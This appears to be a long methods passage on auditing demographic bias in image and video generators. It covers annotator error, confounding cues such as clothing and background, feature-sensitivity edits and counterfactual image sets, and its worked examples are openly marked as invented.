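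The error rate is an estimate, so it needs a large enough sample. If an auditor checks the labels of 40 male nurses and finds 10 mistakes, the 95% interval for the error rate is about 14% to 40%. The corrected share of women among the 100 nurses could then be from 50% to 65%. That range doesn't include the chance variation in the 70 reported women. If the auditor checks 400 men and finds 100 mistakes, the range narrows to about 57% to 62%.

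A correction also needs some standard for what counts as a mistake, and generated people have no true gender. Using a question-answering model as the labeller adds that model's own bias, as *Bias Begets Bias* (2024) notes. There are at least three possible standards, none of them perfect:

- The prompt. An auditor can generate "a male nurse" and see how often the labeller says "woman". But the generator may respond by adding a beard, which makes these men easier to recognise than the male nurses it draws by default.
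- Real photographs of nurses who have said how they identify. These have a real answer, but may look different from generated images.
- The label that people give the same generated person in plain clothes. A mistake then means that the outfit changed the label, which is exactly what the auditor wants to know. The difficulty is changing the clothes without also changing the face.

### When every labeller makes the same mistake

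Auditors often check their labels by measuring how well labellers agree. This helps them find careless labelling and unclear images, but not mistakes that all the labellers make.

Suppose three people label the nurses, and each mislabels a quarter of the men in scrubs as women. If their mistakes are independent, a majority vote will mislabel only 16% of the men. But if the scrubs lead all three to mislabel the same men, the vote will still mislabel 25%. They will also agree on every image, so Cohen's kappa will be a perfect 1.

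High agreement between people and models has the same limitation. Cai and colleagues compared their models' combined labels with human labels and found a kappa of 0.91 for gender and 0.78 for ethnicity. This is good evidence that the models can replace human annotators for that task. But the people and the models saw the same clothes, so their agreement doesn't show whether the clothes influenced both sets of labels.

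Models may also learn mistakes from people or from one another. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) compared a race classifier with two human annotators on 648 images from a huge set of web images. The classifier tended to mix up the same groups that the annotators did. The researchers had trained it on images for which several models agreed with a word in the caption. If all those models relied partly on clothing, the classifier could learn to do so too.

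Leaving out difficult images can also inflate agreement figures. In *Supplementary Materials for DALL-EVAL*, Cho, Zala and Bansal (2023) report that BLIP-2's gender labels matched a human expert's 99.2% of the time on generated images, but the expert had skipped every image in which the gender wasn't reasonably clear. On Adience, a separate set of face images, BLIP-2 was right only 82.4% of the time.

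### A labelling protocol

These problems suggest a procedure for labelling people in generated images:

1. Ask at least three people to label each image, and don't show them the prompt. Someone who knows that the prompt was "a nurse" has another reason to see a woman.
2. Let them answer "cannot tell", and report how often they do.
3. Have one group of annotators label only the faces and another group label the whole images. If the same people do both, they may remember their earlier answers. The crop should include the hair, unless hair is one of the cues the auditor wants to exclude.
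4. Report the labels and the agreement separately for each outfit.
5. Measure the labeller's error rates for each outfit before correcting any totals.

In a large audit, people can label a sample of the images or videos for each outfit while a model labels all of them. The auditor should give the model the same "cannot tell" option that people have. *FAIRT2V* (2026) gives people and a model the same instructions for labelling generated videos, including an "Unknown" option, but leaves the "Unknown" videos out of its score.

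Leaving out people marked as "unknown" can distort the result if one gender is harder to recognise in a particular outfit. Suppose a generator draws 50 male and 50 female surgeons in masks and caps. Annotators recognise 45 of the men, some of whom have visible beards, but only 30 of the women. Among the surgeons with a gender label, 40% are women, although the true share is 50%. If the auditor also reports the 25 unknown cases, readers can work out that the share is between 30% (if all the unknown surgeons are men) and 55% (if all are women).

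The next table shows invented results for nurses in three outfits.

| Outfit | Women, face only | Women, whole image | Kappa, whole image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain T-shirt | 57% | 60% | 0.88 |
| Scrubs | 57% | 70% | 0.93 |
| White coat | 57% | 54% | 0.86 |

Annotators who see the whole image label 3 percentage points more of the nurses in T-shirts as women than annotators who see only faces. T-shirts are a weak cue to gender, so the difference is probably due to cropping, which hides other cues such as body shape. For nurses in scrubs, the difference is 13 points, about 10 more than cropping would explain. White coats have the opposite effect, lowering the share labelled as women by about 6 points. Scrubs change the labels most, but annotators also agree most about nurses wearing them, so an auditor who checked only kappa, a measure of agreement, would trust the least reliable count.

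## Finding which cues carry the score

Correct labels let an auditor count the women and men in a set of images, but they don't show what else differs between the pictures of the two groups. Any such difference could shift an embedding score or sway a labeller, so an auditor should look for these differences before trying to control for them. One way is to hide part of each picture and train a classifier to identify the group from what remains. If the classifier still succeeds with the person hidden, the rest of the picture must contain cues to the group.

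### Covering parts of the picture

Meister, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Gender Artifacts in Visual Datasets*, tested this on real photographs from two large collections, COCO and OpenImages. They took COCO's gender labels from its captions, five per photo. They then covered or removed parts of the photos and trained a new classifier for each altered version. Without retraining, a classifier trained on whole photos might fail on altered ones simply because it had never seen a black rectangle.

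Each result is an AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a randomly chosen photo of a woman gets a higher "female" score than a randomly chosen photo of a man. Suppose three women score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two men score 0.7 and 0.2. The woman scores higher in four of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 67%. Guessing gives 50% and perfect sorting gives 100%. Accuracy would be misleading because 69.2% of the COCO photos show men, so a classifier could reach that figure by always answering "male".

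| What the classifier had to go on (COCO) | AUC |
|---|---|
| The whole photo | 93.4% |
| The person on a black background | 92.7% |
| The background, with the person's exact shape blacked out | 79.6% |
| A list of the objects in the photo | 75.4% |
| The person's outline alone | 74.8% |
| The background, with a rectangle over the person | 70.8% |
| The positions of 17 points on the body | 64.8% |
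| The rectangle alone | 58.0% |
| The photo's average colour | 58.0% |

Even with a rectangle over the person, the classifier did much better than chance. Some of its accuracy came from the rectangle rather than the background, because the rectangle shows how large the person is and where they are. People labelled female filled 18% of the photo on average, compared with 13% for those labelled male. The person's outline shows more, including hair length and the shape of the clothes.

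The average colour result is the most surprising because the classifier had only three numbers per photo, one each for red, green and blue. Meister and colleagues think the classifier worked because many of the men were on grassy sports fields and many of the women were in close-ups, often with lighter skin.

These percentages can't be added up, because the cues in the background mostly overlap with those in the person. The background is informative by itself, but adding it to the person raises the AUC by only 0.7 points. An auditor who compared only the first two rows might wrongly conclude that the background contains no cues.

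Removing the most obvious cues doesn't solve the problem either. In the object list, skateboards, ties and snowboards were the strongest cues for men, and hair driers, handbags and teddy bears were the strongest for women. But a classifier that used only 30 of COCO's 80 object types, chosen at random, still reached 66.8%.

These results show only what a classifier can learn from real photographs. Generated pictures may contain different cues, and a bias score may not respond to every cue a classifier can use. Meister and colleagues also rule out causal claims from their results. *Pinpoint Counterfactuals* (2024) suggests that CLIP, the model behind many embedding scores, may learn to link gender mainly with clothing and context. CLIP got worse at classifying gender after further training on photos in which an image editor had switched people's gender. The study did not test bias scores.

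### What goes with gender in generated images

Some researchers study the link between gender and surroundings in generated images by changing the gender in the prompt and seeing what else changes. Others change the activity, object or place and count the women and men.

Wu, Nakashima and Garcia (2024), in *Stable Diffusion Exposed*, wrote prompts in sets of three that differed only in the gender word, such as "a person", "a man" and "a woman" playing an instrument. The images in each set started from the same random noise, which removes one source of accidental differences. The researchers made about 234,000 images with each of three versions of Stable Diffusion, all now old, and used an automatic detector to list the objects in them.

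One study calculated, for each object, the share of its appearances that came from the masculine prompts. In one of the five prompt collections, this share was 1 for bow ties, 0.91 for baseball teams, 0.31 for children, 0.22 for salad and 0 for veils. Objects named in the prompt mostly appeared equally often for men and women. The differences were in the objects the generator added, so an auditor can't find these cues by reading the prompts.

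The detector was reliable when it reported an object but missed many. In a check of 100 images, it found 235 of the 346 things named in the prompts, and people agreed with all but eight of those detections. Some of its categories are also doubtful. One result ties cocktail dresses, along with suits and bow ties, entirely to masculine prompts, probably because the detector mislabelled formal menswear.

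Girrbach and colleagues took the opposite approach, using prompts that covered 1,405 activities, 737 places, 500 objects and 575 occupations. The table gives the average share of women across their five generators for some groups of prompts.

| | More women | Fewer women |
|---|---|---|
| Activities | Crafts 85%, shopping 83%, pets 81% | Watching films 10%, computer games 9%, car maintenance 8% |
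| Objects | Underwear and swimwear 83%, fruit 63%, textiles 62% | Loudspeakers 28%, musical instruments 27%, vehicles 26% |
| Places | Childcare 60%, shops 55% | Parking and storage 10%, industrial workplaces 9%, baseball grounds 7% |

Objects had less extreme effects than occupations. The share of women clustered around 40% across objects, whereas most occupations produced almost only men. But the researchers dropped any prompt that gave fewer than 100 usable images out of 200, which removed 105 of the 500 objects for one generator, Flux. The figures also depend on how they grouped the prompts. Mowing came out at 3% women when they grouped all activities together and at 15% when they grouped only household chores.

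An object that is harmless by itself may matter in combination with a job. Li and colleagues tested accessories across 36 occupations, with 200 images each, and found that a scarf or a coloured hat had different effects on different jobs. They also examined how Stable Diffusion 1.5 processes the prompt "an assistant wearing a pink hat", which tends to produce women. Removing the part of the embedding that overlaps with "woman" made little difference when they did it for "assistant", "pink" or "hat" alone, but doing it for a whole phrase, such as "a pink hat", produced a man. This is one example, but it suggests that checking cues one at a time can miss some.

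Li and colleagues measured the gender balance by using CLIP to label images that included the accessory. If a scarf makes CLIP more likely to label someone a woman, part of the measured shift comes from the labelling rather than from a change in the people generated. Labelling the people with the scarf covered would help separate the two effects.

Some cues are not objects. *Exposing Hidden Biases in Text-to-Image Models via Automated Prompt Search* describes a program in which a language model writes a prompt word by word. At each step, the program uses the image generator's internal activity to predict which wordings will produce more people of a chosen gender or race, and favours those wordings. The researchers made 100 prompts for each test and ten images per prompt.

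In Stable Diffusion 1.5, adding "focusing intently" to the prompt for an artist raised the share of men from 58% to 79%. Adding "with intense focus" to the prompt for a scientist raised it from 65% to 95%. Neither phrase mentions clothes or props, so an auditor's list of cues should include expression and pose.

The program also found prompts that changed perceived race. About 6% of the people were perceived as Black when the language model wrote prompts without guidance, and 27% when the program searched for prompts that would produce more Black people. Some of the prompts it found involved politics or sport.

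Some of the prompts the search found were not gender-neutral. One was "ethereally beautiful", which made 84% of artists female, and another described a doctor devoted to "her patient's well-being". The researchers used a language model to remove prompts that gave away the gender before calculating their main results, but such filters can miss some. The search's success also depends on the generator. It reached 95% men with Stable Diffusion XL but at most 68% with Flux, where simply asking a language model for subtly biased prompts gave 81%. The researchers had less computing power for the Flux test, which may have limited the search.

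### Listing and counting cues in one audit

An auditor can learn from these studies what to look for, but the cues in a set of videos depend on the generator and the prompts, so the auditor has to list and count the cues in that set. The Sora doctor videos from Sun and colleagues, with their 30 reference videos each of men and women, are a convenient example.

A good way to start listing the cues is with a ready-made checklist. *DALL-Eval* (2022) used 15 items: boots, slippers, jeans, shorts, slacks, dresses, skirts, suits, shirts, uniforms, jackets, hats, ties, masks and gloves. It leaves out glasses, jewellery and stethoscopes, and half of it is useless for close-ups of faces. The auditor should add coats and tools, because Kolli and colleagues found that some of them stay with a job across scenes, as well as hair, colours, lighting, framing, expression and pose.

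Software can suggest cues that the auditor didn't think of:

- *When Cars Have Stereotypes* (2025), a study of generated objects, showed a vision-language model 20 sample images at a time without saying which group each belonged to. The model proposed four features that distinguished them, and the researchers then had it tag all 8,000 images for the features it had found.
- *Describing Differences in Image Sets with Natural Language* (2023) sets out a more direct task, in which a program compares two sets of images and writes a description that is truer of one than of the other.
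- *ConceptScope* (2025) breaks CLIP's representation of an image down into many separate features, such as a particular object or texture. It gives the strength of each feature in each image and marks where it appears. This is useful for embedding tests because it starts from what CLIP registers, though someone still has to look at examples to work out what a feature means.

A person or model should tag every video for clothing, props and scene without knowing which set it came from, although the face will often reveal the gender. The auditor should check a sample of the tags by hand, separately for men and women, because a tagger that records ties on men but misses them on women creates a difference that isn't in the videos.

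A table of cues by set needs to show how the reference sets differ and where the target set lies between or beyond them. Comparing men with women isn't enough, because a cue they share can still affect the scores. If every doctor wears a white coat, the coat can't help a classifier tell male doctors from female ones, but it can shift all the doctors' scores.

A rough index combines the two. It takes the target set's rate for a cue, subtracts the midpoint of the two reference sets, and multiplies the result by the difference between the reference sets:

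$$\text{index}=\left(f_{\text{doctors}}-\frac{f_{\text{men}}+f_{\text{women}}}{2}\right)\times\left(f_{\text{men}}-f_{\text{women}}\right)$$

Here *f* is the share of videos in a set that show the cue. A positive index means the cue should pull the doctors' score towards men, and a negative index means it should pull the score towards women. The figures in this table are invented.

| Cue | Men | Women | Doctors | Index |
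|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long hair | 10% | 90% | 10% | +0.32 |
| Pale top | 20% | 60% | 90% | −0.20 |
| Glasses | 30% | 10% | 60% | +0.08 |
| Soft lighting | 30% | 70% | 50% | 0 |
| Stethoscope | 0% | 0% | 80% | 0 |

Most of these doctors have short hair, which shifts the score towards men, but their pale tops shift it towards women. The amount of soft lighting differs between men and women, but it doesn't affect the score here because the amount for doctors is exactly halfway between the two.

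The index is a way to decide which cues to investigate first. It treats all cues as equally important and unrelated to one another, which won't be true in CLIP's embedding. If a pale top counted for twice as much as hair or glasses in the embedding, its pull would be −0.40 and would exactly cancel the other two. The zero for the stethoscope is also provisional. CLIP might place stethoscopes close to something that is more common in the women's videos, so they could shift the score even though no one in either reference set has one.

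A simple predictor such as logistic regression is enough. It gives each cue a weight and adds up the weights to predict whether a reference video shows a man or a woman. The auditor should calculate the AUC on videos not used to set the weights, for example by splitting the set into five parts and holding out one at a time. For race, the same procedure can compare each group with all the others.

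Small sets limit what this can show. With 30 men and 30 women, random guessing will usually score between about 35% and 65%, so a cue as weak as average colour in COCO, at 58%, could not be distinguished from chance. With 300 of each, the range narrows to about 45% to 55%, and a score of 58% could be. A long list of cues adds to the problem. A common rule of thumb allows one cue for every ten examples in the smaller group, so 30 men and 30 women would support only three. *No rationale for 1 variable per 10 events criterion* disputes the rule, but a model with 20 cues and 60 videos will still fit some chance patterns.

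The auditor can also cover everyone's head in the videos, train an image classifier on the men's and women's videos, and then run it on the doctors. If the classifier labelled most of Sora's doctors as women, although annotators saw nearly all of them as men, that would be good evidence that something below the neck resembles the women's videos. If it labelled most as men, the clothes would be a less likely explanation for the missing association. Sixty reference videos are too few to train the classifier well, so the auditor would need to generate more or build it on top of an existing image model.

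A cue can get a large weight from only a handful of images. In Meister and colleagues' gender predictor for OpenImages, the objects most strongly associated with women included shotguns and goats, and those for men included tiaras and bathtubs. The training photos had fewer than four labelled objects on average, spread over almost 600 categories, so many of these weights probably rest on very few images. The auditor should list the number of images next to each weight and look at some of those images.

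It also helps to remove the top cue and refit the predictor. If the AUC barely changes, other cues contain much the same information. For example, if long hair and earrings appear on the same women, the regression can give most of the weight to either, so a low weight for earrings would not show that they are unimportant.

### When a cue and a group never separate

The hardest case is a cue that appears on almost everyone in one group and almost no one in the other. In another invented example, a generator draws 50 male and 50 female hospital workers, and an embedding test scores each image, with higher scores meaning more like a doctor.

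| | White coat | No white coat |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 49 images, average score 0.04 | 1 image, score 0.01 |
| Women | 1 image, score 0.01 | 49 images, average score −0.02 |

The coat predicts gender with an AUC of 98%, so it will rank first on the auditor's list, but that doesn't show whether the score responds to the coat or to the person. Men in coats score 0.06 higher than women without them, and only the two exceptions to this pattern can help show how much of that gap comes from the coat and how much from gender. Taken at face value, they imply that each accounts for half.

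But if scores for the same kind of person in the same clothes typically vary by 0.02, the 95% interval for the coat's effect runs from 0.002 to 0.058, so the coat could explain almost none of the gap or almost all of it. A set with 25 images in each of the four cells would also total 100 images, but it would be far more useful because the interval would narrow to about 0.022 to 0.038.

Without the two exceptions, "man" and "white coat" would describe exactly the same images, so the data could not show how much of the gap comes from gender and how much from the coat. A logistic regression that predicts gender from the coat would also have no best weight, because a larger weight would always fit slightly better. Software often prints a number anyway, but *Caveats on Using Firth's Penalization in the Model‐Based Regression Standardization* warns that this number depends on when the program stopped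 calculating, and that its standard error grows towards infinity.

Firth's correction is a statistical remedy that penalises extreme weights and always gives a finite answer. In simulations, *Bring More Data!* found it more efficient than collecting data until the problem disappears. It suits an auditor who only wants a stable predictor, but it can't show how a man without a coat would score when there are no such images.

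The auditor's next step depends on why the combination is missing. *Toward New Directions in Human Biology* distinguishes combinations that are impossible from those that are possible but absent. An auditor can't always tell which kind is missing, because even if all 50 men wear coats, the generator's true rate of men without them could be as high as about 6%. If the exceptions are just rare, more images will help. A set of 1,000 images in the same proportions as the table would contain 20 exceptions and narrow the interval for the coat's effect to about 0.021 to 0.039.

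If the exceptions still don't appear, the auditor has to create them, by asking for "a male hospital worker in scrubs" or by editing the clothes in an existing image. A new prompt may also change the pose or the room, so the auditor should tag the new images for the same cues before comparing their scores with those of the old images.

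## Changing one cue at a time and measuring how far the score moves

To get a picture of a man in scrubs, an auditor can generate a new one or edit an existing picture of a man in a white coat. Editing usually keeps more of the original. If a bias score changes when the clothing changes but the person doesn't, the score depends at least partly on the clothing. The size of that change is the score's feature sensitivity.

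Every edit also does something the auditor didn't want.

| Edit | What it destroys | What it leaves or adds |
|---|---|---|
| Crop to the face | Scene, props, body shape, most clothing | Glasses, make-up and perhaps a collar stay; the framing changes |
| Blur the background | Detail in the scene | Broad colours stay; the picture looks more like a studio portrait |
| Black out objects | The object's appearance | Its position and size stay; the picture gains a black shape |
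| Swap the clothes | The original outfit | A new outfit with its own associations, and sometimes a slightly different face |
| Change only the person | The original face, sometimes the hair and body | The outfit and scene stay, but may look odd on the new person |

Cropping is the least selective of these edits. It removes the background and the uniform together, so it can't show which one affected the score, and a tight crop may cut off the hair too. Blacking out an object is more selective, but a black patch in the exact shape of a tie still looks like a tie. Meister and colleagues' classifier could often predict a person's gender from the outline alone. A black rectangle hides the shape but covers more of the picture.

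### Four sets of real photographs

*Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks* (Hirota, Hachiuma and colleagues, 2025) reports the fullest test of feature sensitivity. They tested vision-language models on four benchmarks, which are sets of gender-labeled photographs for testing models for bias. The photographs are real, so the results don't describe any image or video generator.

They first checked how well each cue alone predicts gender. For colour, a classifier was given only an 8-by-8-pixel version of the photograph, and for lighting, a similarly coarse grid of averaged values. For objects, it was given a list of the objects a detector had found, and for background, the photograph with the person blacked out. Each test used equal numbers of women and men, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

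| Benchmark | Photographs | Colour | Lighting | Objects | Background |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO-gender | 4,724 | 56% | 51% | 76% | 61% |
| FACET | 28,785 | 57% | 50% | 71% | 62% |
| MIAP | 5,960 | 58% | 52% | 73% | 58% |
| PHASE | 10,862 | 68% | 60% | 81% | 66% |

Objects were the best predictor in every set, and lighting was close to useless in three of the four.

The researchers then edited each cue at three strengths. They shifted the hue or the brightness by up to 10, 20 or 30 steps on a 255-step scale. They blacked out 10%, 20% or 30% of the objects, but never the people. They blurred everything except the person, with a radius of 10, 25 or 40. To check that viewers could still recognize the person's gender, they asked people to label it in 200 of the most strongly edited photographs. The answers matched the original labels at least 99.5% of the time for every kind of edit.

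They measured bias in two ways. Six models answered "yes", "no" or "unsure" to 81 questions, such as "Is this person selfish?" Their score, YGap, is the share of "yes" answers for men minus the share for women. If a model answers "yes" for 30% of the men and 33% of the women, its YGap is −3 percentage points.

The other five models were versions or relatives of CLIP, which rank photographs by how well they match a text. The researchers gave them neutral prompts such as "A photo of a doctor", took the 1,000 best matches from a set with equal numbers of women and men, and calculated

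$$\text{MaxSkew}=\ln\frac{\text{share of the more common gender}}{0.5}$$

If 567 of the 1,000 photographs show men, MaxSkew is ln(0.567/0.5) = 0.126, which is about the average for the smallest CLIP model on COCO-gender.

Sensitivity is the change in either score as a percentage of its original value. With *M* for the score on the original photographs and *M*′ for the score on the edited ones,

$$\Delta=100\times\left|\frac{M-M'}{M}\right|$$

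Objects and backgrounds had the largest effects. Blacking out 10% of the objects changed the YGap of LLaVA-OneVision, one of the question-answering models, by 20% on average across the four benchmarks. It also changed the smallest CLIP model's MaxSkew by 17%. Shifts in brightness almost always changed the scores by less than 10%.

### Large percentages of small gaps

Some sensitivities are very large, but the underlying scores are very small. The next table shows how the weakest background blur affected five models on COCO-gender.

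| Model | YGap before | YGap after | Change, in points | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mPLUG-Owl3 | −0.92 | −2.53 | 1.61 | 175% |
| LLaVA-OneVision | −1.13 | −3.01 | 1.88 | 166% |
| EAGLE | 0.57 | 0.35 | 0.22 | 39% |
| Qwen2-VL | 2.80 | 2.56 | 0.24 | 9% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | −3.69 | −3.88 | 0.19 | 6% |

The last three models' scores moved by about the same amount, but their sensitivities are 39%, 9% and 6% because they started from different gaps. The first two models' scores moved much further than the rest, so small starting gaps don't fully explain the differences in sensitivity. But LLaVA-OneVision's change of 1.88 points would have given a sensitivity of only 51% if it had started from the same gap as LLaVA-1.5.

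Hirota and colleagues leave out cases where YGap starts below half a point, which removes the most inflated percentages. For a sixth model, InternVL-2.5, YGap went from −0.09 to 0.09, which would have been a 200% change under the formula.

YGap can also be small when a model has several large stereotypes that point in opposite directions, because it averages signed differences over all the questions. For example, a model can score close to zero if it says yes more often for men when asked about mechanics and more often for women when asked about nurses.

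A few of the published sensitivities don't match the raw scores. When the researchers blacked out 20% of the objects in FACET, Qwen2-VL's YGap rose from 0.65 to 1.20 points, an increase of about 85%, but the published sensitivity is 2.5%. For CoCa, one of the CLIP-type models, the published sensitivity to the lightest blur on PHASE is 30%, but the model's average MaxSkew rose by less than 5%. Different ways of averaging might explain the second mismatch. Anyone using these figures should start from the raw scores.

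The formula also discards the direction of the change, even though the direction is informative. In the table above, blurring the background increased LLaVA-OneVision's lean towards women. Five CLIP-type models, four benchmarks and three edit strengths give 60 comparisons for each kind of edit. Blurring the background raised MaxSkew in 59 of the 60, and blacking out objects lowered it in 59 of the 60.

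So the objects may have added to the measured bias while busy backgrounds hid some of it. The sensitivities alone would suggest only that both cues are a problem. An auditor who reports the signed change in the score's own units shows readers the direction and size of each effect, and avoids percentages that look large only because the starting score was small.

### Do the rankings change?

Hirota and colleagues warn that these edits can reverse a comparison between models. On FACET, Qwen2-VL was the least biased of five question-answering models before editing and the second most biased after they had blacked out 20% or 30% of the objects. (InternVL-2.5, whose YGap was 0.00, has to be left out for Qwen2-VL to come first.)

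Qwen2-VL's original lead was tiny. Its YGap was 0.65 points, compared with 0.68 for EAGLE and 0.72 for mPLUG-Owl3. The researchers report no margin of error for these gaps, so the three models were effectively tied. After the edit, Qwen2-VL's gap grew by about half a point, which is more than the original differences, while the others' gaps shrank. The edit therefore did separate Qwen2-VL from the other two.

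The ranking of the CLIP-type models changed less. On COCO-gender, the weakest blur left all five in the same order. Stronger blurs swapped the first and second models, whose scores had started only 0.0015 apart, and also the third and fourth. The most biased model stayed last at every blur strength.

The researchers conclude that current evaluations reflect responses to these other cues rather than gender bias, but their data support only the weaker claim that the other cues contribute. After they blacked out up to 30% of the objects, every CLIP-type model kept more than three-quarters of its original MaxSkew. Masking every object might well have had a larger effect, but these tests don't show how much skew would have remained.

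The researchers also argue that cues which predict gender better shift the scores more. The correlation was 0.54 for the CLIP-type models and 0.31 for the others, so the strength of the cue accounts for roughly 29% and 10% of the variation. The comparison is also uneven because the edits differ in size. A brightness shift of ten steps out of 255 is barely visible, unlike a black box over a bicycle. Lighting might have mattered more if they had changed it as drastically as the objects.

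### One score for bias and stability

Since nobody can remove every unwanted cue from a set of photographs, Hirota and colleagues recommend publishing sensitivity next to bias. They also suggest combining the two:

$$\beta=\text{bias}\times(1+\alpha\Delta)$$

Here Δ is a fraction, so 10% is 0.1, and α sets how heavily instability counts. In their example, one model has a YGap of 0.05 and a sensitivity of 10%, and another has a YGap of 0.03 and a sensitivity of 50%. They would consider the first "more reliably unbiased".

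The formula agrees with them only for some values of α, and they don't recommend one. With α = 1, the first model scores 0.055 and the second 0.045, so the second looks better. The order switches at α = 2, and with α = 3 the scores are 0.065 and 0.075, so the first looks better.

A little algebra shows why. Sensitivity is the change in the score divided by the bias, so multiplying it by the bias cancels the division:

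$$\beta=|M|+\alpha\,|M-M'|$$

The combined score is the bias plus α times the raw change. In the example, the first model's YGap moves by 0.005 and the second's by 0.015. With an α above 2, a point of change counts for more than two points of bias. That is a value judgement, and reporting the bias and the change separately would leave it to the reader.

### Whether the model reacts to the edit itself

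Covering a skateboard with a black rectangle may change a model's answers because the skateboard is hidden, or because ordinary photographs don't contain black rectangles. Suppose a model answers yes for 40% of men and 36% of women, a YGap of 4 points. The rectangles make it answer "unsure" more often, which halves the yes answers to 20% for men and 18% for women. YGap falls to 2 points, so the sensitivity is 50%, even if the rectangles covered nothing connected with gender.

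Hirota and colleagues show mathematically that editing a cue unrelated to gender should leave the score roughly unchanged, provided the edited pictures contain the same range of colours, objects and backgrounds as the originals. Black boxes and heavy blur break that assumption, so the result doesn't apply to them. The researchers' human check doesn't help either, because it tested only what people could still recognise, not how a model reacts.

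A control edit makes the same kind of mark without removing the cue:

- For a blacked-out object, place a box of the same size over an empty stretch of wall or floor.
- For a blurred background, give each person a sharp background taken from a random photograph in the set. This breaks the link between gender and scene without adding blur. Cutting people out and pasting them back onto their own backgrounds would show what the cutting alone does.
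- For a clothing swap, have the editor replace a white coat with another white coat.

*GeoBiaset*, a benchmark for models that predict where a photograph was taken, shows why such a control is useful. It used an image editor to insert a person into 329 photographs of places. One model, GeoCLIP, predicted a location within 2,500 kilometres of the correct one for 81.9% of the original photographs but only 55.3% of the edited ones. The inserted person may have misled the model or covered something useful, or the editor may have altered the rest of the scene.

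To separate these explanations, the researchers blacked out the inserted person and placed an identical black shape on the original photograph. Accuracy was 73.4% for the masked originals and 72.7% for the masked edits. Covering part of the scene lowered accuracy by 8.5 points, and the editor's changes to the background lowered it by another 0.7. The remaining 17.4 points of the drop came from the inserted person being visible.

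The result depends on what fills the mask. With heavy blur instead of black, the two figures were 76.7% and 70.9%, a difference of 5.8 points. A blurred patch still contains the colours of the person's skin and clothes, so blurring probably didn't remove the person completely.

The researchers also blurred the inserted people's faces, which recovered 8.4 points. They attribute the remaining 9.0 points to clothing, visible skin, body and pose. This division is approximate because a blurred face is itself unusual in a photograph. A similar blur on the person's chest would show how much the blur itself affects the score.

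### Changing what people wear

*GeoBiaset* also has the most direct test of clothing among these studies, though the test measures errors about places rather than judgements about people. The researchers inserted people of seven perceived races, with and without a description of clothing associated with each person's perceived race. The table shows how much the description changed GeoCLIP's accuracy at the same 2,500-kilometre threshold.

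| Inserted person | Change in accuracy, in points |
|---|---|
| Black | −15.5 |
| East Asian | −10.6 |
| Southeast Asian | −9.0 |
| Latino | −5.4 |
| Indian | −3.6 |
| White | −1.6 |
| Middle Eastern | +0.4 |

These changes are in addition to the loss from inserting any person. For Black people in race-associated clothing, accuracy fell by between 8.0 and 17.5 points in all seven main models, not just GeoCLIP. The order of the groups varied by model, and in Qwen3-VL the largest drop was 13.7 points, for Southeast Asian people.

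The differences between groups partly reflect the clothing lists. Agbadas and kente cloth suggest particular parts of the world, while people wear jeans and trench coats almost everywhere. A kilt might have shifted the guesses about a White man much further than a polo shirt.

The comparison may also understate the effect of clothing. When the prompt didn't describe any clothes, the editor could still add ones associated with the person's race, so some of the supposedly neutral pictures may already have contained the cue. The editor also inserted the person anew for each version, so pose and size could change along with the outfit. A cleaner test would put a dashiki and a plain shirt on the same inserted person, then do the same for people of the other races.

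### Keeping the outfit and changing the person

Some researchers do the reverse, keeping the clothes and scene the same and changing the person. They call the results counterfactual images, because each one shows how the scene might have looked with somebody else in it. Sets of these images are useful for studying how a viewer or model responds to perceived gender or race.

*Examining Gender and Racial Bias in Large Vision-Language Models* (Fraser and Kiritchenko, 2024) introduced PAIRS, a set of images showing 50 scenes in four versions each: with a Black woman, a Black man, a white woman and a white man. For each scene, Fraser and Kiritchenko generated one picture with Midjourney, then used its variation command to change the person. In 20 scenes the person's job was ambiguous. Someone in scrubs, for example, could be a doctor or a nurse.

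The four vision-language models tested, all from 2023, tended to call the men in scrubs doctors and the women nurses. Across the 20 scenes, all four assigned the male-dominated job to men significantly more often than to women. Since the outfits were nearly the same, clothing probably doesn't explain most of this difference.

The paired pictures were only nearly identical. The researchers compared them by eye and accepted small differences that seemed irrelevant to a human. They argue that a model whose bias grows because of such details has a problem anyway. That is fair when judging whether the model is safe to use, but it doesn't identify the cause of the bias. Random differences should mostly average out over many scenes, but a generator that consistently gave women softer lighting or pinker scrubs would confound every pair.

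In *SocialCounterfactuals*, Howard, Madasu and colleagues (2023) automated the process. They wrote captions that differed only in the description of the person, such as "a White male construction worker" and "an Asian female construction worker". Stable Diffusion turns noise into a picture in steps, and at each step it calculates how strongly each word affects each area. The researchers shared these values between the pictures for some of the steps to keep the layout similar. Sharing them for more steps preserves more of the scene but may prevent the person from changing enough, so the researchers tried many settings, generating 5.4 million images and keeping about 171,000 after filtering.

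CLIP did much of the filtering. A set was kept only if CLIP recognised the intended race or gender in enough of its images. In a manual check, this filter raised the share of images that matched their captions from 90.8% to 97.5%. But it also favours people who look typical of their group to CLIP, and the researchers then used the images to test CLIP and similar models. Another filter required the images in a set to have a CLIP similarity above 0.2. That seems lenient, because the portraits in Mucher and colleagues' audit averaged 0.5 or more without any attempt to match them.

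The scores from this set need a baseline too. For race and gender, the researchers retrieved 12 images per job from 12 groups and calculated MaxSkew for the most frequent group. CLIP averaged 1.02, which corresponds to that group taking almost three of the 12 places instead of one. But 12 images drawn at random from a large balanced pool would also average about 1.0, because they would rarely include exactly one from each group. CLIP may still favour particular groups for particular jobs, but this average doesn't show it. Another model, ALIP, averaged 1.40, which is harder to explain by chance.

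Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos*, controlled clothing more strictly. They started with 48 real photographs of people in six jobs and had an image editor change only the face, producing ten combinations of race and gender for each photograph. The intended race and gender were both visible in 97.9% of the results. The editor could adjust hair or accessories slightly where the new face would otherwise look implausible.

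Researchers showed five vision-language models pairs of images made from the same photograph. The models tended to choose the men when asked who earned more, and the women when asked whom the user would feel more comfortable approaching. Putting a new face on the original body can look strange, so the researchers checked whether mismatches or changed expressions explained the results, and concluded that they didn't. Some of the findings also held up with a different image editor. This is good evidence that the models respond to faces even when the clothes and scene stay the same.

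### How much expression and lighting matter

The matched pictures must also have similar expressions and lighting. *Social perception of faces in a vision-language model* (Hausladen, Knott and colleagues, 2024) tested CLIP on 18,000 synthetic faces that varied in one attribute at a time, and measured how closely each face matched phrases such as "a photo of a friendly person". Changing the lighting moved these scores about as much as changing the age did, and changing the smile moved them more.

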